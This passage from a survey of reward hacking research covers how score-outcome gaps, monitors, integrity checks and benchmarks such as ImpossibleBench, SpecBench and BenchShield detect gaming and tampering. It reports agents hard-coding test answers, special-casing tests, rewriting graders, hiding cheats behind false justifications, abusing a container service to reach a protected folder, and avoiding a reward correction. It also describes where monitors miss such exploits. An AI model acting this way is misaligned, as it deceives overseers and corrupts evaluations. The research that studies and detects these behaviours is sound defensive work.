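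An ensemble can also supply the reward during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers using the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The average remains exploitable if one member greatly overrates an answer. Using the lowest score helps prevent overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

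That condition fails when all the members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five hacks that their ensembles did not prevent. For example, about 8% of the answers in a chatbot's preference data were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers were. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length, while those optimised for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The reward models probably all extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike their training data, so their agreement reflected a shared error.

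Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its judges share, just as a single reward model's scores cannot reveal its own error. Suppose four judges give an answer 7, 8, 8 and 9 points. The answer may deserve 8, with errors of −1, 0, 0 and 1. Or it may deserve 5, and every judge may have added 3 points for its confident tone. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between judges, are the same in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the judges' errors.

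Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If every judge's error has the same variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance to 62.5% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges on the one that the biased average favours.

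In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four judges.

Ensembles still reduce hacking. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one slightly improved the chosen answers and made their scores less inflated. Disagreement among reward models can therefore be a sign that a policy is exploiting one model's peculiarities, but agreement is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting a fault they share.

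### Judges with rubrics

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model, called the verifier, grades the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this reward can fail. In a verifier failure, the verifier gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric limitation, the verifier applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

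The researchers trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with its answers graded by either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. Because only the grader differed, a gap between the verifier's score and the panel's pointed to verifier failure.

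At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar types of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, inferring a claim that the answer never made, or giving credit for being on the right topic.

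Using a stronger verifier in medical training did not correct for flaws in the rubrics. A panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content.

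Both failures are proxy gaming, but detecting them requires different evidence. A second judge using the same rubric can catch verifier failure but will repeat the rubric's omissions. To catch omissions, an operator needs a judgement of the whole answer that doesn't depend on the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the training judge and the rubrics. It takes this measurement during training because hacking begins late and scores taken only at the end can miss the decline.

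### Finding when hacking begins

Testing whether a detector finds the start of hacking is hard without knowing when the hacking started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to make the starting point known. One judge scores each response against the rubric. Another checks whether the response exploits a planted weakness, for example by praising itself, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it does. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

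Because the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, the average gap between the total and the clean score is half the share of responses that contain the planted feature. For example, a gap of 0.2 means 40% of responses contain it. CHERRL dates the start of hacking to the first training step at which both this gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses pass set thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result, with the earliest and latest as a range.

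Each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, contained four planted biases. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the planted feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. Self-praise rarely accompanied good answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets.

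The researchers then tested detectors that could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores. Their own detector, a language-model agent, compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and searches for the step at which it became common. Its best version found all six starting points with a combined error of 120 steps. One run, where the change was gradual, accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate still fell within the reference range. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, given the same logs, had combined errors of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Monitors that examined training steps one at a time missed three of the six runs.

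It makes sense that comparing checkpoints helped, because a stylistic shortcut can look normal in any single response and become suspicious only when it spreads. The test was easier than real training in one respect, because each run had a single planted bias. It also included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure the detector's false-positive rate.

### What if there is no second measure?

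The main objection to using the score-outcome gap is that it requires a good independent measure of the outcome, which designers lack. If they had one, they could train on it instead of the proxy.

A measure can be too expensive to use in training but still practical for checking. Training may require scores for millions of answers, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel of three expensive models on only 300 prompts per subject at each checkpoint. Keeping the measure out of training also protects it, because a measure used in training becomes another proxy the system can exploit.

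A held-out judge is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model, PaLM 2, that was not trained on those data. They found more hacking with PaLM 2, apparently because the larger reward model made some of the same errors as the reward models used in training.

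Even a separate judge can be wrong. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model used by Gao and colleagues gave the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48 points and an answer about potholes 0.55. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with independent errors, which would let an auditor separate the judges' shared errors from the measures' own noise. Suitable measures may be hard to find. The two held-out models that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

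Some methods don't need a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model answer prompts with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97 and stopped improving at about the same time as that score. Evaluator stress tests instead alter an answer's superficial features to see whether its score changes.

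The probability measure relies on the rubric being sound, though. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the measure kept improving to the end of training, but the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. CHERRL's log-reading agent does not need a second score, but it still needs some idea of what a good response looks like to recognise a shortcut, and that idea acts as an informal second measure.

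When no automatic measure is trustworthy, people can judge a sample of answers. Suppose reviewers compare answers from the trained and original models on 400 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. If the models are equally good, each should win about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A 40% win rate for the trained model would be four standard errors below half, which is strong evidence that it got worse. A few hundred comparisons can therefore show that a model declined while its proxy reward was rising.

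Human labels fail when the system has learned to fool people. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Reviewers who watched it from the same viewpoint would have approved, so the gap between their labels and the proxy reward would have been close to zero.

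## How can specification gaming be told from honest failure?

A gap between score and outcome can come from gaming or from ordinary mistakes that the scorer didn't catch. An operator who treats all gaps the same way will either flag many honest failures as gaming or miss real hacks.

Kezendirane built a test environment in which specification gaming and honest failure both happen often. The agent receives a list of orders and has to work out from delivery records how much of each order arrived, citing the records as evidence. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's submitted list that it has marked complete. True progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry. The agent can game the visible score with two of its tools. One can remove orders from the list, and the other can mark an order complete before the agent has done the work.

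The table gives the details of the three equal-gap runs mentioned earlier, each of which had six required orders.

| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Gap | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, but got two quantities wrong and left evidence out of a third entry | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reconciled three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
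| Reconciled three orders and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The final reports from these runs could mislead a detector. The honest run's report overstated its accuracy, while the report from the run that removed orders was literally true.

### Undoing the suspected manipulation

The last column of the table comes from undoing the suspect actions, a method called counterfactual repair. Kezendirane's program first replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and confirms that every result matches the record. Before each action, it checks whether the action would remove a required order that the agent has not resolved, or mark an order complete when no entry cites that order's own evidence. It counts either one as an attempted exploit.

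The program then takes the final state, reverses one kind of manipulation and recalculates the score. The exploit succeeded only if the original score is higher than the recalculated one. In the third run, restoring the missing orders leaves three complete out of six. The honest run contains nothing to reverse. An attempted exploit can fail, for example if an agent marks an order complete too early and then does the work anyway.

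A falling score does not by itself prove gaming, because undoing honest work lowers the score too. For example, if an agent reconciled an order correctly and then marked it complete, clearing that mark would lower its score. The repair separates the runs only because Kezendirane decided beforehand which actions defeat the purpose of the task. It also doesn't show intent, since an agent that removes orders because it misunderstood the tool gets the same label as one that removes them to raise its score.

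### How well did the monitors do?

Kezendirane used these labels to test monitors on 60 runs by an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, which was not instructed to cheat. Fourteen runs contained an attempted exploit, and in 12 of them the exploit raised the score. Another 35 runs were honest failures, and 29 of those had scores above their true progress. A monitor that flagged every run whose score exceeded its true progress would raise 29 false alarms and catch at most 14 exploits, so at most a third of its flags would be correct.

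Before collecting the data, Kezendirane required the monitors to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 when comparing attempted exploits with those 29 failures, and to flag no more than 20% of all honest failures. Llama's AUROC of 0.64 was too low, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.80 met the AUROC target. Gemini caught 9 of the 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure. Llama's 95% interval, 0.53 to 0.77, overlaps with Gemini's, so the size of Gemini's advantage is uncertain.

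The simple two-rule check did better than either model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm. But the rules implement the same two definitions that Kezendirane used to label the attempts, so the result shows only that a program can find an exploit that someone has defined exactly in terms of recorded actions. With just 14 attempts, the true recall could also be as low as about 78%.

Spelling out the evidence did not reliably help the monitors. In one condition, they received the full log and a list of changes that a program had extracted from it, such as which required orders the agent had removed. The list added no new information, but it might have made the evidence easier to use. With one prompt, Llama caught 13 of 14 exploits with the list, up from 10 without it, but its false alarms rose from 10 to 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini caught fewer exploits with the list.

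Llama's false alarms had little to do with the gap between visible score and true progress. In a later study with a smaller agent, Llama flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In all but two of those failures, the visible score was below true progress because the agent had done correct work but not marked it complete. Llama seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate, and slightly more often when the task failed.

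### An exploit that nobody had listed

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. Suppose an agent has completed two of four required orders, for a score of 0.5. It then adds two orders from another batch to its list and completes them. It has now completed four of six, so its score rises to 0.67, but its true progress is still 0.5.

Gemini flagged none of the five scripted runs that used this trick. Its explanations described the extra orders correctly in 16 of 20 judgements across different prompts and sets of evidence, but it classified the runs as incomplete work. It flagged nothing even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress, a definition that covers the trick.

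Another 25 runs gave the same result. The upper limit of the 95% interval for Gemini's recall is 43% from the first five runs and 13% from the 25 new ones. All of these runs followed one script, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini would handle other unlisted exploits.

The two-rule check also flagged none of the 25. Llama read the ordinary log and flagged all 25, and it flagged none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But its explanations all described the agent removing required orders, when the agent had added optional ones. A reviewer who looked for the removal would not have found it and might have dismissed a correct flag.

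Counterfactual repair also works on this exploit, since removing the extra orders from the list returns the score to 0.5, but someone first has to suspect those orders. Kezendirane suggests asking a monitor to recalculate the score without the questionable action, but does not test whether that would help.

### Three detectors on the same programs

In programming tasks, a detector must distinguish code that games its tests from code that is merely wrong. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three detectors on 154 hard problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. The agent works in a folder that contains the problem, some test cases and a script that runs them, and it can edit any of these files. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten.

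The three detectors made different mistakes. The first flags a program that passes the visible tests and fails a held-out one. The second flags any change to the test files. The third is a language model that reads the problem and the finished program, then classifies the program as a hack, a heuristic shortcut or a legitimate attempt.

| Detector | Example of a false alarm | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|
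| Held-out tests | A correct method that ran too slowly | A shortcut that also worked on the held-out tests |
| Test-file edits | An agent that deleted the test script after its correct program had passed | Answers written directly into the program |
| Language-model judge (GPT-5) | A legitimate program with an adjustable parameter | Code written to match a faulty test that the judge never saw |

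Across three commercial coding agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven were hacks, three were heuristic shortcuts and four were honest failures. Each honest program failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures would have removed those false alarms, but it could have let through agents that mix a real solution with a few memorised answers. Some other hacks were so incomplete that they failed the visible tests too, so a search limited to passing programs would have missed them.

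GPT-5 had the best record overall. On problems with clear requirements, it raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the sample contained only 12 true hacks, and people mainly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed could have gone unnoticed.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contained an error. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with 0.7% of the others. GPT-5 made two false alarms and two misses on the ambiguous problems, and Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of its disputed verdicts there defensible. An agent that corrects a wrong test may be doing what the user would want, so the file change alone is not enough to tell whether the agent is gaming.

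### Tests that no honest program can pass

Disputes over labels make detectors hard to evaluate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of these disputes by making honest success impossible. It alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. A "one-off" task changes a single expected answer, for example by requiring a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime. A "conflicting" task has tests that require two different answers to the same question. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test.

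Here a program that follows the description always fails, so a pass alone shows that the agent broke the specification. In ordinary tests, a pass is normally weak evidence of hacking, because honest runs pass too. The method measures how readily a model games its tests, and it provides labeled hacks for testing other detectors. It cannot be used to monitor real work, where the tests are supposed to be passable.

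In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of 180 impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. All of these passes came from special-casing, which means adding an exception to the program to satisfy the faulty test.

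The labels are not perfect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for instance by stopping it from compiling. An agent that edits such a file may be repairing it.

Some passes might also come from confusion about which instruction takes priority. One of Zhong and colleagues' looser prompts told the agent to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but it could not do both. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1%. Ghosh's results suggest that confusion is not the whole explanation. Telling Sonnet not to special-case tests reduced its cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. The sentence "This session is recorded" also reduced them, to 6, even though it did not clarify the task.

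Zhong and colleagues then gave transcripts of successful cheating to Claude models acting as monitors. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one cheat that a monitor missed, the agent had to stop a database program from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated value. The agent gave the old name priority and justified this as "backward compatibility", which means keeping older code working. The monitor accepted this justification, although the change contradicted the task. Backward compatibility is often a good reason for a design choice, so to recognise the excuse as false, the monitor had to understand what the repair was for.

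### How much of a gap is deliberate?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the score-outcome gap, calculated as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Agents build 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. On this view, an honest program should pass both sets, so any positive gap counts as hacking.

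Three of the programs they examined show how different the causes of a gap can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler written by Codex | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features that worked alone but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Failure to reject invalid programs |

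The first case is clearly gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program then looked up each input and returned the stored answer. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure favoured high scores on the visible tests and selected the table.

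The database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts did not share the information needed for a query that used all three. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking. Claude's C Compiler had never been optimised on these tests. People supervised its development against a different test suite, which contained only valid programs, and it handled over 97% of the valid held-out combinations correctly.

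Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Features that failed in combination and unhandled edge cases accounted for much more of the gap. The researchers also found larger gaps for less capable models, which they interpreted as more reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that weaker models are worse at building large programs, and the visible tests are too easy to reveal it.

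Another experiment supports that explanation for some tasks. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could do the work once the tests covered it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agents. An operator who assumed that these agents were cheating would look for exploits when the agents needed better tests or more skill.

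### When are rules enough?

Rules work well when someone can list the forbidden actions in advance, the record shows those actions clearly, and honest agents have little reason to take them. Kezendirane's two known exploits meet all three conditions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) creates the same conditions by adding exploits to an ordinary environment and routing every action through a program that detects when an agent uses one. Fixed rules also work well for protected test files and reward code, as long as the agent cannot alter the record.

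Special-casing fails the first condition because an exception can be written into a program in too many forms to list. On the 55 cheats that Ghosh collected, fixed rules caught 27 and a language-model judge caught all 55. The rules and the judge each flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. In Kezendirane's study, the ranking was reversed. One of the rules Ghosh tested searched for values copied from the tests, so it missed exceptions that used ordinary values such as zero. The judge could detect from the code that an exception had no basis in the task.

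These cheats were easy to catch, however. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent admitted the exception in all 55 cases, and the judge could identify the cheats from that report alone. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses a mechanical check that counts a cheat as exposed if the agent admits it or if the cheat's effects contradict the type of action the agent declared. A cheat is harder to expose this way when the agent gives a plausible false reason for it, like the appeal to backward compatibility.

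Judges can also rely on the wrong evidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested them on agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed otherwise. On customer-service tasks, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, and the judges tended to believe confident closing messages. On tasks involving personal apps, no judge exceeded 0.54, and the judges tended to give too much credit for long sequences of actions. False claims of success differ from gaming, but a judge swayed by confident language would be easy to mislead about either.

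*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with judgement. A program first scans each passing run for suspicious events, such as the agent reading a project's version history, where the official solution may be stored. Language models then decide whether the agent earned the pass. They call an unearned pass a violation only if there is evidence that the agent used a specific way around the task, chose to do so deliberately, and affected the grade or intended to.

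One agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its output begin with them. Luo and colleagues classed this as a violation. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, even though the task required an existing one. It received credit that the rubric did not allow, but nothing suggested that it was trying to exploit the grader.

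People do not always agree on such cases. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher. The automated process matched their answers on all 31, but these were presumably the easier cases. Language-model judges can disagree even more. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild existing programs, nine judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models.

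The evidence of intent an operator needs depends on how they will use the verdict. To check whether a benchmark score is accurate, they should discount every unearned pass regardless of intent, including the seven tests in the wrong file. If they plan to penalise the behaviour in training, they should count only violations, because penalising honest mistakes as cheating would teach the agent little about which shortcuts to avoid.

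## How is tampering with the reward detected?

Reward tampering is often easier to detect than specification gaming. A program can detect that a grading script has changed regardless of why the agent changed it, but recognising specification gaming requires an understanding of what the task is for.

### Two ways to corrupt a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses tampering with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. In simplified form, an agent's action can affect its reward by three routes:

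```
action --> world ----> observation --> reward
action --> sensors --> observation --> reward
action --> reward function ----------> reward
```

The designers want the agent to use the first route, which is to improve the world so that the reward function detects the improvement and rewards it. The second route is to tamper with the function's inputs, and the third is to tamper with the function itself.

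In the paper's main example, an agent in a grid world earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area and loses reward for moving rocks there. It can tamper with the reward function by stepping on a tile that changes a rock's value from −1 to +1. In another version, it can tamper with the inputs by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function then works as written but counts diamonds that do not exist.

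Each route needs its own protection:

| Link | How an agent can abuse it | What can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Action to reward function | Rewriting the grading code or the file that stores the score | A comparison with the original code, or a second grading with a trusted copy |
| Action to sensors or input files | Giving false information to an intact grader | Protected inputs, or a second source of information about the same facts |
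| Action to world | Satisfying a badly chosen measure | No integrity check, because the reward process is working as designed |

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automatic verifiers. Verifier integrity means that the model cannot interfere with the checking mechanism, and specification adequacy means that the mechanism checks for the right thing.

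As with an inflated reward model, the rewards alone cannot reveal tampering. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of two buttons earns a point and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons swapped or the scorekeeper began to report the opposite of every result. Independently checking one of the reversed reports shows which happened, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. A real grader might be wrong only occasionally, so one correct result would not rule out tampering.

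Where possible, a program rather than a language model should compare the reported score with the checked result. When Nik Khah put the checked result in a prompt, the language model Qwen2.5-72B always flagged a scorekeeper that reported false scores, but it also flagged an accurate one 38% of the time when nothing had changed. The model had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which may have made the task harder.

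### Checking a grader step by step

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built an integrity check for agents that train machine-learning models. The agent works in a folder that contains the training script, the data and the script that calculates the final score, and it can edit all of them. The check has four steps:

1. A program calculates a hash of the grading script before and after the run. A hash is a short code derived from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it.
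2. During the run, the program logs which files the training code opens. This shows whether the code read the held-out test data, which honest training never needs.
3. After the run, a clean copy of the grading script, kept outside the agent's folder, scores the trained model again.
4. The program compares this score with the one the agent's folder reported.

Suppose the reported accuracy is 95%, the clean copy gives 71%, and the grader's hash has changed. The changed hash proves that someone edited the grader, and the two scores show that the reported result is 24 points too high. If the hash had changed but the scores agreed, the agent might only have added a comment. If the scores differed but the hash and file log showed no edits, the cause might be ordinary variation, so Atinafu and Cohen label such runs inconclusive. This happened in 11 of 240 control runs with an editable grader, in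 which the control agent made no edits.

None of these steps requires judging intent, because a broken grader makes the reported score unreliable whether or not the agent meant to break it. However, someone has to decide in advance that the grading script is off limits. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues, in formal terms, that tampering is undefined until the designers specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent must leave alone.

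Atinafu and Cohen first tested the defences with scripted attacks. When the agent could edit and read everything, every attack succeeded, whether it changed the grader or read the test data. Scoring with a clean copy of the grader stopped only the attacks that changed the grader, and blocking access to the test data stopped only those that read it, so both defences were needed to stop both kinds of attack.

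The study then ran ordinary agents, built on two small language models and told to improve the score. These agents tried to change the grading in half of the runs and never opened the test data. The study counts any edit to the grading script as an attempt, so some edits may have been harmless. Scoring with a clean copy of the script reduced successful tampering to zero and made the median run 25–31% longer.

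The check raised no false alarms in 960 control runs, but this was an easy test because the control agent changed nothing. The runs don't measure how often the check would flag an honest agent that had a good reason to edit the grading script.

### Channels that nobody listed

Reward tampering by language models was once hard to produce. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether models would progress from flattery to tampering over a sequence of training tasks. It found tampering only in very rare cases, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024).

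Tampering is much more common when it is an easy way to earn reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the number puzzle mentioned earlier, in which a model has to combine numbers to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. Because the researchers keep the original puzzle, they can calculate the true reward exactly.

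Two models learned to cheat in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of puzzles, always by rewriting the test. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B was trained without such examples and cheated on 61% of puzzles. It changed the target to a number it could reach and never edited the test file.

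Hashing only the test file would have caught all of the first model's cheating and none of the second's. Comparing both files with the originals, apart from the line for the answer, catches the cheating by both models. In this environment, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited something other than that line, so the comparison works without solving the puzzle. Four of the language-model judges that Quan and colleagues tested also classified 98–100% of tampering examples correctly.

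The file comparison is less useful outside the puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat in a setting where every hack left an edited file. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained model ordinary programming problems from a collection called HumanEval. A monitor classified 38% of the programs that passed the visible tests as cheating, up from 3% before training. These programs copied expected values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers, neither of which required editing a file.

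Recent benchmarks try to block many ways of tampering at once. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the verifier rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it from an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. Before computing the reward, it also stops any processes the agent left running. *sudo L7* (2026) checks the grader's hash against the published release and takes the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file the agent could modify. It also records signs of possible tampering, such as altered system packages.

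*Multi-step SWE* attacked its own verifiers and added a check for every attack that worked. These checks protect against the attacks its developers thought of. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) instead copies only the expected outputs into a new environment and grades them there, so tricks that depend on leftover files or processes fail even if no one anticipated them.

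But even an allowed output can contain an exploit. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The verifier rebuilt the project from scratch with the agent's submitted changes, which included a setting that turned off part of the proof checking. The run received full marks. Neither comparing the grader's hash nor grading again in a clean copy would have detected this, because the submission would have turned off the same check each time.

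### Following the whole path to the reward

BenchShield tries to catch such cases by tracking everything that can influence the score. Before a run, it reads the task's files and builds a graph of which components can affect which others. It then follows four things through the graph: content the agent controls, protected information, failures, and material left over from earlier runs. It reports a weakness if, for example, content the agent controls can reach the grader's settings or the grader can count a crash as a pass.

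A task can have a weakness that an agent doesn't exploit. In one task, the correct answers were available online, and some agents downloaded them while others did the work honestly. BenchShield therefore also collects evidence during the run, including what the agent could see and change, what the grader received and where the score came from. It applies fixed rules to this record in order and uses language models for questions the rules cannot settle, such as whether a submission does what the task intended.

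Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 runs from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Human annotators found reward hacking in 314 of them, for a total of 419 separate episodes. The collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately provoked, so the 69% rate is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The collection also covers more than tampering, since some agents read hidden answers or submitted work that followed the task's wording but not its intent.

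In 110 episodes, one step opened the exploit and a separate step affected the outcome. The two steps were of different types in 106 of these episodes. For example, an agent might first gain control of a trusted file and then use it to supply a false score or make the grader treat a failure as a success. Reading protected information opened 69 exploits but was the final step in only 4, while untrustworthy scores and mishandled failures opened 5 and were the final step in 77.

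A detector that checks only the final score may therefore miss how the agent changed it, and one that checks only for forbidden access will also flag failed attempts. Such chains are hard to classify as a single kind of hacking. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, so inspecting the environment only at the start would miss most attempts.

BenchShield's pre-run checks recovered 77–100% of the complete exploit chains, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner, BenchJack, recovered 23–94%. These figures pool five scans of each task. BenchShield also reported more types of weakness per task than BenchJack, but the comparison measured only recall, so it does not show how many of those warnings were false.

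To test the evidence collected during runs, Zheng and colleagues ran honest solutions and replayed known exploits on 60 tasks where the earlier checks could not show whether an agent had cheated.

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no exposed weakness | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exposed weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
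| Exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported 96% accuracy covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict. Counting the other 18 runs as failures lowers it to 84%. A language model that saw only transcripts was 36% accurate on a separate sample of 40 runs. That is worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with that particular detector and makes it a poor baseline.

Some of BenchShield's correct verdicts depended on a language model's judgement. In one task, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The program it submitted also reduced the masses of the robot's parts almost to zero in the grader's physics model. This change happened only when the grader ran the program, so the record of the agent's own actions showed no rule violation. A language model found the exploit by reading the program and its edit history.

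Another agent discovered that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password, and used that service to write an answer into a protected folder. The grader rejected the answer, but the checks made before the run could not have found this route, because the service was part of the platform and did not appear in the task's files.

Running the grader in a separate environment is still worthwhile, because for each of four types of weakness it would have closed the known exploit routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks. But none of the six isolation methods that Zheng and colleagues examined helped with graders that treat failures as passes or accept work that misses the task's purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns that more capable agents may find ways around most defences, including isolation.

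### When the reward comes from a person

An agent can also tamper with its reward by preventing a change to the reward function. In one version of the grid world, the reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for collecting rocks until it visits a user, who corrects the function. An agent that plans to preserve its current reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Comparing a hash of the reward function with the original would not detect this, because the function never changed.

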